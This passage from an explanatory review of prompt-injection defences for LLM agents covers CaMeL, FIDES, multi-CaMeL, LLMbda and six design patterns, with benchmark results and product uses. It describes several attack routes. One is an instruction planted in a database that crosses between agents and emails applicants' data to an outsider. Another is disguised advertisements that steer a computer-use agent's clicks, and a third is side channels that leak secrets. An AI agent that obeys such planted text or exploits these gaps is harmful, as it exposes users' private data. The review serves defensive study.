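The privileged model has to write code to handle each tool's output without having seen any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's designers had done. An agent that reads tool outputs as they arrive can usually work out the format itself.

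*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a much lower task completion rate for CaMeL. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their own setup, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Policies reduce usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no policies, so they measured how much usefulness is lost by separating the two models, but not how much is lost with full protection. Without a policy, the report in the example would go to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

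CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, using GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. A company might accept this overhead for payments but object to it for routine lookups.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest. Shumailov co-wrote both this study and the original CaMeL paper, so independent tests on current models would be useful.

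### False values from trusted sources

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent can take and where data can go, but not whether the data is true. If an attacker has changed a supplier's account number in the company database, the tags still show a trusted source and the policy allows the payment. RobustRAG limits the influence of a few false documents, but CaMeL has no comparable check on a false record.

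An outsider can also distort the content of a permitted step. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Similarly, one supplier's email could make the model omit a rival's offer from a comparison, and every tool call would still match the manager's request. A policy could require outgoing messages to contain only content from trusted sources, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email.

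### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

For some requests, the necessary steps depend on the data. If a user says "do the tasks due today in my to-do list", the privileged model can't write a program for tasks it hasn't read. It can include branches for cases it expects, such as paying an invoice that matches an order and reporting one that doesn't, but the agent can't add a new kind of action once the program is running.

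Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the necessary steps depend on the data in 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. A company whose work resembles the banking tasks should therefore expect to lose more than the benchmark average.

A fixed program can also miss an obvious mistake. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent requested data about one machine or period and received data about another. The program continued anyway because the privileged model had written it before the wrong data arrived.

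### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he finds such rules hard himself. A loose policy lets attacks through, while a strict one causes approval fatigue.

Clearer approval requests would help a little. Microsoft suggests showing the user where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. In the earlier example, the manager could then see that the address came from notes a supplier had edited.

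CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. This rule applies to the whole run, and CaMeL has no natural way to express it. Another rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, after it had done all the earlier work.

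CaMeLoT converts the program into a model of every path it could take and checks those paths against the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program, for instance by adding the missing approval. Because the method simplifies loops, it rejects some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a recipient's address, can't be checked until the program runs.

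### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a system's behaviour rather than the content of its messages. If an agent emails a supplier only when the budget has money left, the supplier can infer from any email that money remains. The timing or number of requests can also reveal information.

Noninterference, the strict remedy, requires that changing the secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues settled for a weaker property, which restricts directly copying secrets but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Full noninterference would have blocked almost every outgoing call once the agent had read anything private.

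Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. Its tags can miss a secret's influence on a value when the program skips a branch because of that secret. The software around the interpreter also retries programs that a policy has blocked, so repeated refusals can gradually reveal private data. Their alternative, LLMbda, has a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference covering agents that write and run their own code. The proof does not rule out leaks from observing whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent built with LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and was about as useful as CaMeL without policies.

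### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a coordinating agent that could call on a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached a privileged model, and the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

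Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately and keeps the tags attached. They compared the arrangements on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Model | Attack success rate, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
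| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. The success rates are tiny, but an attacker who targeted this gap would probably succeed more often.

### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also hides untrusted data in variables and checks labels before tool calls. However, its main model plans one step at a time and can ask to see a tightly restricted answer about that data from the quarantined model. For example, if a user wants a calendar event for any meeting request in the last three emails, the quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the emails contain one. An outsider might make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. This lets FIDES handle some tasks whose steps depend on the data.

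The AgentDojo tests left out this restriction on answers. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies, and none against either that agent or FIDES with policies enforced. They emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies, or 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 model. For a company still deciding whether to enforce policies, the comparison with the unprotected agent is more relevant. That agent completed 84% of tasks on average, while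 FIDES completed 50%.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend narrower agents, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build one:

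| Pattern | How it works | What someone can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The user's request determines the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Outside text can alter the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can affect the answer about itself |
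| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | Outside text can alter the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text can alter values and content within the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request still determines what the software looks up |

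The simplest patterns suit much of the purchasing agent's work. A manager who reorders the same air filters each month needs only an action selector with a fixed list of products and suppliers. Comparing offers from new suppliers calls for one of the more flexible patterns, which let outsiders influence more of what the agent does.

### Agents that operate a computer

A policy can control a tool for sending email because its effect is clear, but a click on a screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through such clicks. Because the privileged model has no access to the screen, it writes a program with branches for every situation it predicts, and the program checks the screen before acting. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with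 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

The researchers report that the system retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model when allowed five attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 tasks without the defence. The adapted system completed 62 of these in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 with a single attempt. In practice, someone would also have to identify which attempt had succeeded.

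The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

Foerster and colleagues left out data policies because clicks have no fixed meaning for a policy to check. They also found a weakness they call branch steering, in which an attacker misleads the agent about when to use an existing action, without adding a new one. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it, because the program already included a step for dealing with cookie notices. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent this.

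### Use in products

Google's Chrome browser has a safeguard partly inspired by CaMeL. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that can veto each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the unfiltered web page. But the model that plans the actions does read web pages, so an outsider's text can still influence the plan. The critic's decision is also a model's judgement, so Chrome's design does not provide CaMeL's guarantee.

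Microsoft has gone further in adopting information-flow control, although its features are still experimental. It worked with GitHub on an optional version of the Copilot command-line tool that labels data and checks policies for selected tools. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but if an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into a private repository, it would be wrongly labeled as trusted.

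FIDES became available to developers in May 2026 as part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers must label each data source themselves, and the software treats the output of any tool they leave unlabelled as trusted and public. An unlabelled email tool could therefore let a stranger's message through as trusted data. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. Doing so would be safer but would block more legitimate work until they had labelled everything.
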